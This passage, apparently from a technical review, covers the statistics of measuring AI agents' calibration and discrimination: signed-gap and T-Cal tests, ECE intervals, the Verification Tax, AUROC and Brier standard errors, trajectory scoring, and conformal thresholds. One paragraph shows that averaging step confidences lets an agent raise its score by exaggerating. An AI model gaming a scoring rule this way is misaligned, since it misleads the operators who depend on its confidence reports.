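Suppose an agent reports 0.9 on half its tasks and 0.5 on the other half, and succeeds on 70% of both. Every score is wrong by 0.2, but the errors cancel, so the signed gap is zero. A signed-gap test therefore detects miscalibration in only 5% of studies, which is its false alarm rate, whether each study has 100 runs or 100,000.

An old remedy is to fit a line on the log-odds scale:

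$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \log\frac{c}{1-c} .$$

A calibrated agent has an intercept $\gamma_0 = 0$ and a slope $\gamma_1 = 1$. The agent in the example has a slope of zero because its success rate doesn't change with its score, so a test of both coefficients would detect the problem. But a straight line can't follow errors that change direction several times. In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) simulated a success rate that swung repeatedly above and below the stated confidence. The test of both coefficients usually failed to detect the finest swings, even with 10,000 examples.

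*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called Cutoff Calibration Error, which is the largest net error over any interval of scores. In the example, half the runs fall in an interval that contains 0.9 but not 0.5, and each has an error of 0.2, so the cutoff error is 0.1. The smallest cutoff error a study can detect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as it does for the signed gap. A low cutoff error also limits how much an operator could gain by adjusting the scores before acting on them, provided the adjustment keeps their order. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) proves that a guarantee for every possible adjustment requires raising the measure to a power of at most 2/3, which slows the rate to $n^{-1/3}$.

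Researchers can also test the bins jointly. They square each bin's gap $g_b$, multiply by the number of runs $n_b$, divide by the variance of one outcome, and add up the results. Squaring prevents positive and negative gaps from cancelling. For a calibrated agent whose scores were not fitted on the test runs, the total roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per bin. The table gives the runs needed for 80% power when every score is wrong by the same amount and outcomes have a variance of 0.2.

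| Error at every score | Signed gap, all errors in one direction | Five bins, any directions | Ten bins, any directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 39 | 64 | 81 |
| 0.15 | 70 | 114 | 144 |
| 0.10 | 157 | 257 | 325 |
| 0.05 | 627 | 1,026 | 1,299 |

Keeping errors in different bins from canceling out therefore takes about 60% more runs with five bins and twice as many with ten, but errors that cancel within a bin still go undetected.

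### Testing ECE against a calibrated null

The simulation that measures binning bias, which redraws every outcome from the stated confidences, can also test for miscalibration. The p-value is the share of simulated ECEs that are at least as large as the real one. If it is below 0.05, a calibrated agent with the same confidences would produce an ECE this large less than 5% of the time. The simulated ECEs have the same upward bias as the real one, so the test needs no separate correction. It also works for any other calibration measure.

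For the ten worked runs, the observed ECE is 0.305 with five bins, and the simulated agent reaches that value with a probability of 0.055. With ten bins, the observed ECE is 0.425 and the probability is 0.011. Because the verdict depends on the number of bins, researchers have to choose that number before they see the outcomes. The simulation also treats runs as independent, so the test raises too many false alarms when repeated runs of one task share their outcomes.

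### T-Cal

Lee and colleagues built their test on squared gaps and removed the bias from the statistic itself. Write $u_i = y_i - c_i$ for the outcome of run $i$ minus its confidence. For a single confidence score per run, their statistic is

$$T = \frac1n \sum_b \frac{1}{n_b} \sum_{\substack{i \neq j \\ i,j \in b}} u_i\,u_j .$$

Each term multiplies the errors of two different runs in the same bin. If the agent is calibrated, these errors are independent with mean zero, so their product averages zero, and so does $T$. If the agent is overconfident throughout a bin, both errors tend to be negative and their product tends to be positive. The correction that Kumar and colleagues studied has the same purpose, but their analysis covers only scores that take a limited set of values. For the ten worked runs with five bins, $T$ is 0.009. This is not unusual for a calibrated agent with the same scores,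 for which $T$ would have a standard deviation of 0.033.

The test can only find errors that persist across neighboring scores. In the simplest version of the smoothness assumption, the gap changes by at most $L$ times the difference between two scores. With $L = 1$, an agent that is overconfident by 0.10 at a score of 0.80 is still overconfident by at least 0.05 at 0.85. Lee and colleagues also assume that the scores cover the whole range fairly evenly. Under these conditions, they use about $n^{2/5}$ bins, which is six for 100 runs and 15 for 1,000. The smallest error they can reliably detect then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/5}$, and they proved that no test can make it shrink at a faster rate. Halving the detectable error takes 5.7 times as many runs, compared with four times for the signed gap.

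If we assume only that the gap is a continuous function of the score, no number of runs is enough to detect miscalibration. The gap could switch between positive and negative over intervals narrower than the spacing between scores, so any finite sample would look calibrated. Lee and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, every test with a 5% false alarm rate would miss some model with a calibration error of 0.1 at least 95% of the time. The false alarm rate doesn't depend on smoothness, so a positive result is valid even if the gap isn't smooth.

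Nobody knows how smooth an agent's errors are, so an adaptive version of T-Cal tries 2, 4, 8 and more bins, and makes each test stricter to allow for the number of attempts. By its formula, 100 runs call for about a dozen tests, each at a significance level of about 0.4%, which makes miscalibration considerably harder to detect in a small study. The rate also includes an unknown constant factor, so it can't give a number of runs by itself. A researcher can estimate that number by simulation, choosing a plausible pattern of errors, drawing outcomes from it, and counting how often the test detects it at each sample size.

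The experiments with real models used thousands of images. On 8,000 of them, a classifier recalibrated with one method passed with an ECE of 1.84%, but the same classifier recalibrated with another method failed despite a lower ECE of 1.57%. The second method produced a limited set of scores, so Lee and colleagues tested each score separately with a binomial test. Testing each score separately also suits agents that report round numbers.

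### An interval for the squared error

A confidence interval shows how large the calibration error might be, which a test result does not. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) derives one from nearly the same statistic, with $n_b - 1$ in place of $n_b$ to reduce its bias. The noise in the estimate shrinks at different rates for calibrated and miscalibrated agents. If the true gap is zero, the products contain only noise multiplied by noise, and their average shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Otherwise the products also contain noise multiplied by a fixed gap, and the average of those terms shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. The usual interval, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is based on the slower rate in both cases and can extend below zero.

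Sun and colleagues compute the interval for a miscalibrated model, adjust it to stay above zero, and add zero itself if the estimate is small enough to come from a calibrated one. For one confidence score between 0 and 1, $B$ bins of equal width and a 5% level, the cut-off for adding zero is

$$\frac{1.64\,\sigma_0\sqrt B}{n}, \qquad \sigma_0^2 = 2\int_0^1 c^2(1-c)^2\,dc = \frac1{15} .$$

With 100 runs and ten bins, this is 0.013, or 0.12 after taking the square root. An agent whose estimated error is below 0.12 is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. With 500 runs, this threshold falls to 0.05.

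The interval requires the same kind of smoothness as T-Cal, scores that cover the whole range, and a number of bins that grows faster than $n^{1/4}$ but slower than $n$. In simulations with only 100 examples, the 90% intervals contained the true value at least about 90% of the time, while bootstrap intervals contained it much less often when the model was nearly calibrated. For an Alzheimer's prediction model, the bootstrap interval of 3.0% to 11.3% suggests miscalibration, but the new method's interval of 0 to 8.3% doesn't because it includes zero.

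Sun and colleagues also asked four language models to state their confidence on 100 questions about business ethics. The ordinary ECE with 20 bins was 37.3%, 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2%, and only the first model was significantly miscalibrated. These intervals are less reliable than those from the simulations, because stated confidences often cluster on round numbers, which violates the method's assumption that they cover the range. The method also assumes that the model didn't train on the test items. When the researchers evaluated an image classifier on its own training data, its estimated calibration error was close to zero, so an agent that has seen a benchmark's tasks may look calibrated on those tasks but not on others.

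### The Verification Tax

The tests above ask whether an agent is miscalibrated. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, asks how precisely anyone can measure its calibration error. Let $m$ be the number of labelled runs, $e$ the failure rate and $L$ the smoothness constant. Like Futami and Fujisawa, Wang weighs the errors that $B$ bins can hide, up to $L/B$, against the noise, but the noise term, about $\sqrt{eB/m}$, now includes the failure rate. The two are equal when $B = (L^2m/e)^{1/3}$, and the estimation error is then of order

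$$\left(\frac{L\,e}{m}\right)^{1/3} .$$

Wang argues that no method based on randomly sampled runs can do better, and uses the formula to calculate "verification floors", below which a difference in calibration counts as noise. With $L = 1$, the floor is 0.112 for SWE-bench Verified (500 software tasks) at a 70% failure rate, and 0.136 for GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions) at a 50% failure rate.

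These floors are rough guides, not limits. The theorem gives the error only up to an unknown constant factor, which Wang sets to one. The smoothness constant is also uncertain. For one model on 14,042 questions, Wang estimated it at 1.41, with an interval from 1.13 to 3.02. The floors also use $e$ in place of the variance of an outcome, which can never exceed 0.25. Replacing the $e$ values of 0.70 and 0.50 with 0.25 lowers the two floors to 0.079 and 0.108.

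The proof that no method can do better also has gaps. It requires enough scores near $1-e$, and its lower bound is smaller than the formula by a power of $\log m$. Wang conjectures that the logarithm is unnecessary. *On Estimation of $L_r$-Norms in Gaussian White Noise Models* (Han, Jiao and Mukherjee, 2017) solves the closely related problem of estimating the average absolute value of an unknown function from noisy observations. For functions of this smoothness, the best possible error is of order $(n\ln n)^{-1/3}$, slightly smaller than $n^{-1/3}$. The paper's class of functions is a little broader than Wang's, but the result is strong evidence against the conjecture. A second proof in *The Verification Tax* avoids the logarithm, but it compares patterns of miscalibration that all have the same calibration error, so it can't show that this error is hard to estimate.

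The limit is also for the worst case, in which the gap crosses zero many times. In Wang's simulations, the error approached the cube-root rate only as the number of crossings grew. If an agent is overconfident at every score, its calibration error equals its signed gap, which can be estimated from 500 runs with a standard error of about 0.02, far below 0.112. Wang shows in an appendix that the faster $1/\sqrt m$ rate is also possible when the errors follow a curve with one unknown parameter.

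Wang also wrongly applies the calibration floors to accuracy. On 1,534 law questions, Wang treats a difference of 0.04 in accuracy between models as noise because it is below a calibration floor of 0.175. Wang's separate formula for accuracy gives a floor of about 0.023 for the same questions.

Under the paper's other limit, detection fails when $m \times e$ is below about 1. This limit applies to a gap as large as the failure rate, such as when an agent reports certainty and fails 5% of the time. A single failure proves that this agent is miscalibrated, but it fails only once on average in 20 runs, and an 80% chance of seeing at least one failure takes 32 runs. If the agent reports 0.975 instead, the gap is half as large and the signed-gap test needs about 600 runs. Passing the threshold of 1 therefore makes it possible to detect the largest gaps but doesn't ensure that smaller ones can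 be detected.

### Can unlabelled runs say anything?

Wang also states that evaluation without labels provides "zero information" about calibration. In the proof, an agent produces identical scores in two hypothetical worlds. The scores are calibrated in one and as miscalibrated as possible in the other. A method that doesn't use outcomes gives the same estimate in both, so it must be badly wrong in at least one.

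This rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible agent, but unlabelled runs may still be informative if something is known about the agent or the task. For example, a second model that detects a missing file in a patch provides evidence about the outcome, and its verdicts would differ between the two worlds. Such verdicts are noisy labels, and a researcher needs some true labels to measure how noisy they are.

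Wang's experiments add little support. They test whether a model's confidence predicts the size of its calibration gap, and most of the correlations are not significant. But each correlation is computed from only a few bins. Several have a value of −0.50 and a p-value of 0.67, which is consistent with three data points, too few to reliably detect a relationship.

### Does the cost grow exponentially with the number of steps?

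Wang claims that each extra step an agent takes multiplies the number of runs needed to verify the agent. If every step has a smoothness constant of 2, Wang calculates that a ten-step agent needs 1,024 times as many runs as a single-step model. Tools would make verification impossible with any number of runs, because a search or database lookup can turn a tiny change in input into a large change in output.

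Wang's proof doesn't establish that the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. It shows that the constant for the whole system is at most the product of the constants for its steps, plus one. Putting this into the formula for the number of runs gives an upper bound, but the claim needs a lower bound. The actual constant could stay at 1 however many steps there are. Wang measured one real two-stage system and found a constant of 3.05, compared with 1.41 for its first model alone. Two stages are too few to distinguish exponential growth from any other kind, and the estimates are imprecise.

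A whole run can count as one prediction, with one score and one outcome, however many steps it takes. Smoothness then concerns only how the success rate, averaged over all runs with the same score, changes with that score. An unreliable search tool may lower the success rate at every score without creating a jump anywhere. The signed-gap test doesn't require smoothness, and for a gap of 0.10 it needs 157 runs whether each run has one step or 50, as long as $s^2$ is the same. Longer runs cost more each, and calibrating every step separately is a larger task, but neither makes the number of runs grow exponentially.

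### Why rare failures are harder to judge

Wang's claim that better models are harder to audit is true in a relative sense. As failures become rarer, outcomes vary less, so the absolute error of any calibration estimate falls. But the failure rate falls faster, so the error grows relative to that rate. The table assumes an agent whose scores are nearly constant, so $s^2$ is about $e(1-e)$.

| Failure rate | Standard error of the signed gap, 200 runs | Standard error ÷ failure rate | Runs to detect a gap of half the failure rate |
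|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.032 | 11% | 73 |
| 10% | 0.021 | 21% | 282 |
| 5% | 0.015 | 31% | 596 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 70% | 3,105 |

If an overconfident agent's calibration gap is half its failure rate, it fails twice as often as it predicts. For an operator who plans human review around the predicted failures, this matters as much at a 1% failure rate as at 30%, but detecting it at 1% takes about 40 times as many runs. Measuring the full calibration error to within a fixed fraction of the failure rate is harder still. By Wang's formula, the number of runs grows as $1/e^2$, so when the failure rate drops tenfold, it takes 100 times as many runs, compared with about 10 times as many for the signed gap.

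Strong agents have already reached this range. Kimi-K2.5 failed 3.5% of telecom tasks in the results of Oh and colleagues. If it had reported a 0.99 chance of success on every task, it would have failed 3.5 times as often as it predicted, but the signed gap would have been only 0.025. Detecting that gap would take about 420 runs, nearly four times the 114 tasks in the set.

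## How precisely AUROC and the Brier score can be estimated

The AUROC is also imprecise when failures are rare. It averages over every pair of one success and one failure, so with only a few failures, each appears in a large share of the pairs, and one with an unusual score can shift the estimate a lot.

### The standard error of AUROC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula that is still in common use. For $n_1$ successes, $n_0$ failures and an AUROC of $A$, the standard error is

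$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}} .$$

The term $A(1-A)$ is the variance of a single comparison between a success and a failure. If all $n_1 n_0$ comparisons were independent, the other two terms would be zero. But a failure with an unusually high score outranks many successes, so comparisons that share a run tend to come out the same way. $Q_1$ is the probability that two random successes both outrank the same random failure, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random success outranks two random failures. Subtracting $A^2$ from each gives the covariance between two comparisons that share a run.

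$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error changes little between plausible distributions. They therefore recommended using a simple exponential model, which gives $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$.

For an AUROC of 0.70, these are 0.538 and 0.576. With 70 successes and 30 failures, the formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21 + 69 \times 0.048 + 29 \times 0.086}{2100}} \approx 0.054 .$$

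With 90 successes and 10 failures, the standard error is 0.077. If the 2,100 pairs in the first case were independent, the standard error there would be only 0.01.

| Runs | 30% fail | 10% fail | 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.077 | 0.104 |
| 200 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.073 |
| 500 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.046 |

The number of runs with the rarer outcome limits the precision. Adding 900 successes to the sample with 10 failures would lower the standard error only from 0.077 to 0.070. The exponential model isn't symmetric, so if runs are scored by uncertainty instead of confidence, and failures should therefore score higher, the two results for 100 runs become 0.060 and 0.096. The figures are accurate enough for planning, but not to the third decimal.

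These standard errors are also large compared with the differences that agent studies report. Kaddour and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex on 100 tasks. Its standard error is about 0.06, so a 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70 and includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. For an agent with four failures on 114 tasks, like Kimi-K2.5 on telecom service, an AUROC of 0.70 would have an interval of about 0.48 to 0.92. Bouchard and Chauhan resampled tasks to get their intervals and found a median half-width of 0.10 even among settings with at least 20 runs of the rarer outcome. They treat their rankings of confidence scores within each setting as descriptive.

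Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, resampled a large patient dataset and recommended testing a prediction model on at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. If an event is a failed run, an agent that fails 30% of the time produces 100 events in about 330 runs, but one that fails 3.5% of the time needs nearly 2,900. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warn that such rules of thumb can give a sample that is too large or too small, because precision also depends on the spread of the predictions. They recommend choosing the width of the confidence interval first and calculating the sample size from it.

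AUROC is still one of the easier quantities to estimate. In simulations of a well-calibrated model with about 100 events among 461 patients, *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports a mean 95% interval width of 0.09 for the AUROC and 0.46 for the calibration slope, the coefficient $\gamma_1$ in the log-odds test for miscalibration.

### Comparing two scores on the same runs

When researchers compare how well two confidence scores rank runs, such as the agent's stated confidence and the agreement among repeated runs, computing both scores on the same runs makes the comparison more precise. A failure that looks like a success tends to lower both AUROCs, and this shared error cancels in the difference. If the two AUROC estimates have variances $V_1$ and $V_2$ and correlation $r$, their difference has variance $V_1 + V_2 - 2r\sqrt{V_1V_2}$.

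DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, introduced the standard way to estimate this variance without assuming a distribution. It works as follows:

1. For each success, compute the share of failures it outranks, counting ties as one half.
2. For each failure, compute the share of successes that outrank it.
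3. Do the same for the second score, and subtract its values from those of the first, run by run.
4. Divide the variance of the differences among successes by $n_1$, divide the variance among failures by $n_0$, and add the two results.

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the AUROCs. Skipping the third step gives the standard error of a single AUROC. In the ten worked runs, the five successes outrank 100%, 100%, 90%, 60% and 20% of the failures. The AUROC is the average of these shares, 0.74. The full calculation gives it a standard error of 0.18, and the Hanley–McNeil formula gives 0.16. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* also found that the two methods agreed closely on 40 drug discovery datasets. They disagreed most on the datasets with only eight and 16 positive cases.

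To plan a comparison, write $V$ for the variance of one AUROC multiplied by the number of runs. At an AUROC of 0.70 with 30% failures, $V$ is 0.285. Detecting a true difference of $d$ in 80% of studies then takes

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 2V(1-r)}{d^2}$$

runs. For a difference of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.5, this is 7.84 × 0.285 / 0.0025, or about 900 runs.

| Correlation between the two AUROC estimates | Runs if 30% fail | Runs if 10% fail |
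|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,790 | 3,640 |
| 0.3 | 1,250 | 2,550 |
| 0.5 | 890 | 1,820 |
| 0.8 | 360 | 730 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 360 |

If each score had its own set of runs, each set would need 1,790 runs at a 30% failure rate. With a correlation of 0.5, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is 0.14 with 114 tasks and 0.21 with 50 tasks.

The correlation in the table is between the two AUROC estimates, and it is usually a little lower than the correlation between the scores. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) calculates sample sizes for equal numbers of cases and controls and a baseline AUROC of 0.80. Its results imply that scores correlated at 0.5 give AUROC estimates correlated at about 0.45. Raising the correlation between scores from 0.3 to 0.8 cut the required sample by 68% for continuous scores and 49% for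 scores that can take only a few values.

Emir and colleagues also conclude that scores with fixed values need more cases. But they used a different variance formula for each kind of score, and neither formula has a term for the number of values. The extra cases therefore reflect the choice of formula and are weak evidence of how ties affect the number of cases needed.

DeLong's method can miss real improvements when it compares a calibrator with a version that has an extra feature, and both are fitted on the test runs. If the feature is useless, the two calibrators rank the runs almost identically, and the difference between their AUROCs no longer follows a normal distribution.

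### When the normal approximation fails

The usual 95% interval is the AUROC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the ten runs in the worked example, it extends from 0.39 to 1.09, although an AUROC can't exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that estimates are skewed toward 0.5, especially when the true value is close to 1.

They suggested a way to check whether the symmetric interval is reliable. An AUROC of $A$ with standard error SE is as precise as a proportion based on $m = A(1-A)/\mathrm{SE}^2$ independent pairs, of which $m(1-A)$ would be in the wrong order. If $m(1-A) < 5$, the interval is unreliable. At an AUROC of 0.70, $m(1-A)$ is 22 with 30 failures in 100 runs, but 4.8 with four failures in 114 runs. At an AUROC of 0.95, ten failures in 100 runs are too few.

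Alternatives are an exact binomial interval for $m$ pairs, or an interval calculated on the log-odds scale as $\log\frac{A}{1-A} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{A(1-A)}$, with both ends then converted back. The log-odds interval always stays between 0 and 1, and for the ten worked runs it is 0.32 to 0.95. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) compared several methods on 10,000 simulated studies per setting. With 20 cases, 20 controls and a true AUROC of 0.9, the symmetric intervals contained the true value only 88–90% of the time. The log-odds interval contained it near 95% of the time, and was only slightly too narrow when one group was nine times as large as the other.

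Kottas and colleagues also proposed an interval that can be calculated from just the AUROC and the total number of cases. This makes it useful for published results that give no other detail, but it assumes the two groups are the same size. When one group was nine times as large as the other, which is typical of a strong agent, the interval contained the true value only 76–78% of the time.

When every success outranks every failure, the estimated AUROC is 1 and the log-odds interval can't be computed. We can still get a cautious lower limit by matching each of the $n_0$ failures with a different success, which gives $n_0$ independent pairs, all in the right order. The 95% lower limit is then $0.05^{1/n_0}$. This is 0.74 for ten failures and 0.47 for four, so four failures are too few to rule out chance by this method. A permutation test, which shuffles the outcomes among the runs and recomputes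 the AUROC, is a better test against chance. It remains valid with few failures and with tied scores.

Ties are common because agents tend to state round numbers. Kottas and colleagues found that the log-odds interval still worked when they sorted scores into five equally filled categories, but its accuracy varied more from one setting to another. Agents' scores can be far more concentrated than that. If an agent reports 0.95 on all 100 runs, its AUROC is exactly 0.5 and DeLong's standard error is zero, while the Hanley–McNeil formula, which assumes no ties, gives 0.063 if 30 of those runs failed. If only five runs have a different score, those five determine how far the AUROC is from 0.5. Counting the distinct scores, and the successes and failures at each, shows whether the scores are this concentrated.

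### The Brier score

The Brier score is an ordinary average of squared differences, so it needs no bins and has no upward bias in small samples. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, derived its exact sampling variance for weather forecasts. METplus' *Appendix D Confidence Intervals*, part of the manual for a set of forecast-checking tools, writes the formula out in full, and for outcomes of 0 or 1 it reduces to the variance of the squared differences divided by $n$. The standard error is therefore

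$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } (c_i-y_i)^2}{\sqrt n} .$$

In the ten worked runs, the squared differences have a standard deviation of 0.31, so the Brier score of 0.301 has a standard error of 0.10. Ten runs are far too few to show that the agent is really worse than a constant confidence of 0.5, which would score 0.25. Over 100 runs, a calibrated agent that always reports 0.7 would have a Brier score of 0.21 with a standard error of 0.018.

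Comparing two scores on the same runs involves subtracting one squared difference from the other for each run. The standard error of the average result is the standard deviation of the results divided by $\sqrt n$. Suppose an agent always reports 0.9 but succeeds 70% of the time, and a correction lowers every score to 0.7. The correction lowers the squared difference by 0.32 on each failure and raises it by 0.08 on each success, for an average improvement of 0.04. Detecting this improvement with 80% power takes about 165 runs, whereas the signed-gap test needs 41 to show that the original scores are too high. The comparison takes more runs because 0.7 has a lower expected Brier score than 0.9 only if the true success rate is below 0.8, the midpoint. The data must therefore show that the gap is larger than 0.1, not just larger than zero. When both scores are constant and the corrected one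 is right, the comparison always takes four times as many runs as the signed-gap test.

Bradley and colleagues found that when the forecast event is rare, it takes a few hundred forecasts to show that a forecaster does better than always reporting the long-run average.

The Brier score can't separate calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures. Consider two agents that each succeed on 70% of tasks:

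- Agent A reports 0.7 every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.
- Agent B reports 0.7 on half its tasks and succeeds on 90% of them, and reports 0.3 on the rest and succeeds on 50%. Every score is 0.2 too low, but its AUROC is 0.74.

Both agents have a Brier score of 0.21. Agent B is more useful, because raising all its scores by 0.2 would lower its Brier score to 0.17, while no recalibration would lower agent A's.

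Grouping runs by score separates the two properties:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar c_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \bar y(1-\bar y) ,$$

where $\bar y$ is the overall success rate. The miscalibration term is 0 for agent A and 0.04 for agent B, and so is the discrimination term. The equation is exact if all runs in a group have the same score. But the groups are bins, and they bring back the small-sample bias. For a calibrated agent with a constant 70% success rate, splitting 100 runs into ten groups at random would raise each of the two terms by about 0.02 on average. The errors nearly cancel in the total, which is why the Brier score itself is unbiased. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) derives approximate sampling variances for the separate terms.

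### Scoring every step of a run

The Brier score is an example of a proper scoring rule, one that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, extended the idea to agents that report a confidence at every step. Their Trajectory Proper Score (TPS) is

$$\mathrm{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, S(F_t, Y) ,$$

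where $F_t$ is the confidence at step $t$, $Y$ is the final outcome, $S$ is a proper scoring rule and the weights $w_t$ add up to 1. By default, early steps count more, because a warning is more useful early on. In a four-step run, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each run has the same total weight however long it is, and contributes a single value to the average, so standard errors still depend on the number of runs.

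An agent maximizes its expected TPS only by reporting the true probability of success at every step. If researchers instead average a run's confidences before scoring them, an agent can score better by exaggerating. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 at the first step and then moves to 0.7 or 0.3. An honest agent's average is 0.6 or 0.4, which is 0.1 away from the true probability at the second step. An agent that reports 0.9 or 0.1 at the second step averages exactly 0.7 or 0.3 and gets a better expected Brier score.

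Raghu and colleagues tested the score on 201 runs of τ²-bench by Gemma 4 31B, which succeeded 44% of the time but mostly reported confidences of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. They passed the confidences through a cross-fitted curve that mapped these values to about 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. This lowered the AUROC by 0.010, or 0.3 standard errors. It raised the TPS by 5.67, or 43 standard errors, under a logarithmic rule, which gives $\ln F_t$ for a success and $\ln(1-F_t)$ for a failure.

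The logarithmic rule exaggerates the improvement. A step with a confidence of 1.00 in a failed run would score minus infinity, so Raghu and colleagues capped confidences just below 1, at $1-10^{-6}$. Each such step then scores −13.8, compared with −3.0 for a confidence of 0.95, and a different cap would have changed the result considerably. The average squared error still fell from 0.543 to 0.243 under the Brier rule, which needs no cap.

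AUROC depends only on ranking, so more runs wouldn't help it detect the change. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also stresses this limit. The AUROC moved slightly here only because cross-fitting applied a different curve to each half of the runs. When Raghu and colleagues applied five order-preserving changes, the AUROC was identical each time, while the logarithmic TPS varied by 5.7. A power calculation for AUROC therefore can't be used to estimate how many runs it takes to find miscalibration.

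Detecting an error this large also doesn't require a new score. Recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.54 to 0.08, and even a few runs would have shown that confidences near 1 were too high. TPS is more useful for showing what recalibration didn't fix. The corrected confidences had a TPS only 0.008 better than reporting the average success rate at every step, so they were close to calibrated on average but gave almost no information about which runs would succeed.

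### Runs that never finish

All these estimates depend on which runs a study includes. Raghu and colleagues also made 500 attempts at WebShop, a simulated online store. 163 runs finished with a known outcome, 145 reached the 30-step limit, and 192 ended because the agent produced output the software couldn't read. The researchers excluded the unreadable runs, leaving 308. Keeping only the finished runs would have dropped 47% of those. The runs that reached the limit were three times as long as the finished ones, which suggests harder tasks, yet the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups.

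Dropping runs that reach the step limit can hide severe overconfidence. Suppose 60% of the finished runs succeeded and average confidence was 0.6 for both finished and unfinished runs. The agent would look calibrated on the finished runs, but if reaching the step limit counts as failure, its overall success rate is 32% and the signed gap is +0.28. Dropping the unfinished runs also removes 145 failures from the AUROC calculation, which may change the AUROC if the agent ranks those runs differently.

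The direction of the change depends on the measure and the confidence scores. When Raghu and colleagues scored the stopped runs as failures, the logarithmic TPS of the recalibrated confidences improved from −0.816 to −0.657. Those confidences were mostly below 0.5, so each added failure added only a small penalty. A confidence score based on the probabilities of the agent's words averaged above 0.5, and its TPS fell by 2.07.

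Whether a run stopped at its step limit counts as a failure depends on the question. An operator who enforces the same limit gets no result from the run, so the outcome is 0. If the question is whether the agent would have succeeded with more time, the outcome is unknown. Raghu and colleagues continued stopped runs up to ten times each on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents. Among the 87 runs they could analyze, the average chance of eventual success was 24%. About two thirds never succeeded, but 23% succeeded in more than half of their continuations.

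Raghu and colleagues excluded the 192 unreadable runs because the agent's own errors ended them, whereas their method assumes that a stop carries no extra information about the outcome. For an operator who needed the purchase made, these runs are known failures. With them included in the total, an evaluation of finished runs alone would cover only a third of the 500 attempts.

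## How many runs a conformal threshold needs

A conformal threshold, like AUROC, depends only on how the scores rank. Its guarantee holds on average even with very few runs, but a single threshold set from few runs can fall well short of it.

### Building the threshold

Suppose an operator wants to catch at least 80% of an agent's failures, so the tolerated error rate $\alpha$ is 0.2. The threshold takes four steps:

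1. Collect $n$ failed runs that played no part in building the confidence score.
2. Sort their confidences from low to high.
3. Compute the rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Take the confidence in position $k$ as the threshold, and review every new run at or below it.

The five failures among the ten worked runs have confidences of 0.25, 0.65, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90. To catch 80% of failures, the rank is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, rounded up to 5, so the threshold is 0.90. This threshold would also send three of the five successes to review. To catch 90% of failures, the rank would be 6, but there are only five scores, so the operator would have to review every run.

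A usable threshold therefore requires $k \le n$, so $n \ge 1/\alpha - 1$. The minimum is 9 runs for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With exactly 9 runs at 90% coverage, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores.

The rule works because a new failure is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions when ranked together with the old ones. It falls in the first $k$ positions with probability $k/(n+1)$. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the resulting bounds:

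$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \text{average coverage} \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1} .$$

The lower bound holds for any score and any sample size, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. With a poor score, the operator has to review more successes to catch the same share of failures. The upper bound also requires scores without ties. If an agent reports 0.95 on 40% of its failures, a threshold of 0.95 catches all 40% at once, and coverage can end up far above the target.

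### What one calibration set delivers

This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. In practice, the operator collects one set and computes one threshold from it, and the coverage of that threshold stays fixed for as long as it is in use. That coverage may be high or low, depending on which runs happened to be in the calibration set.

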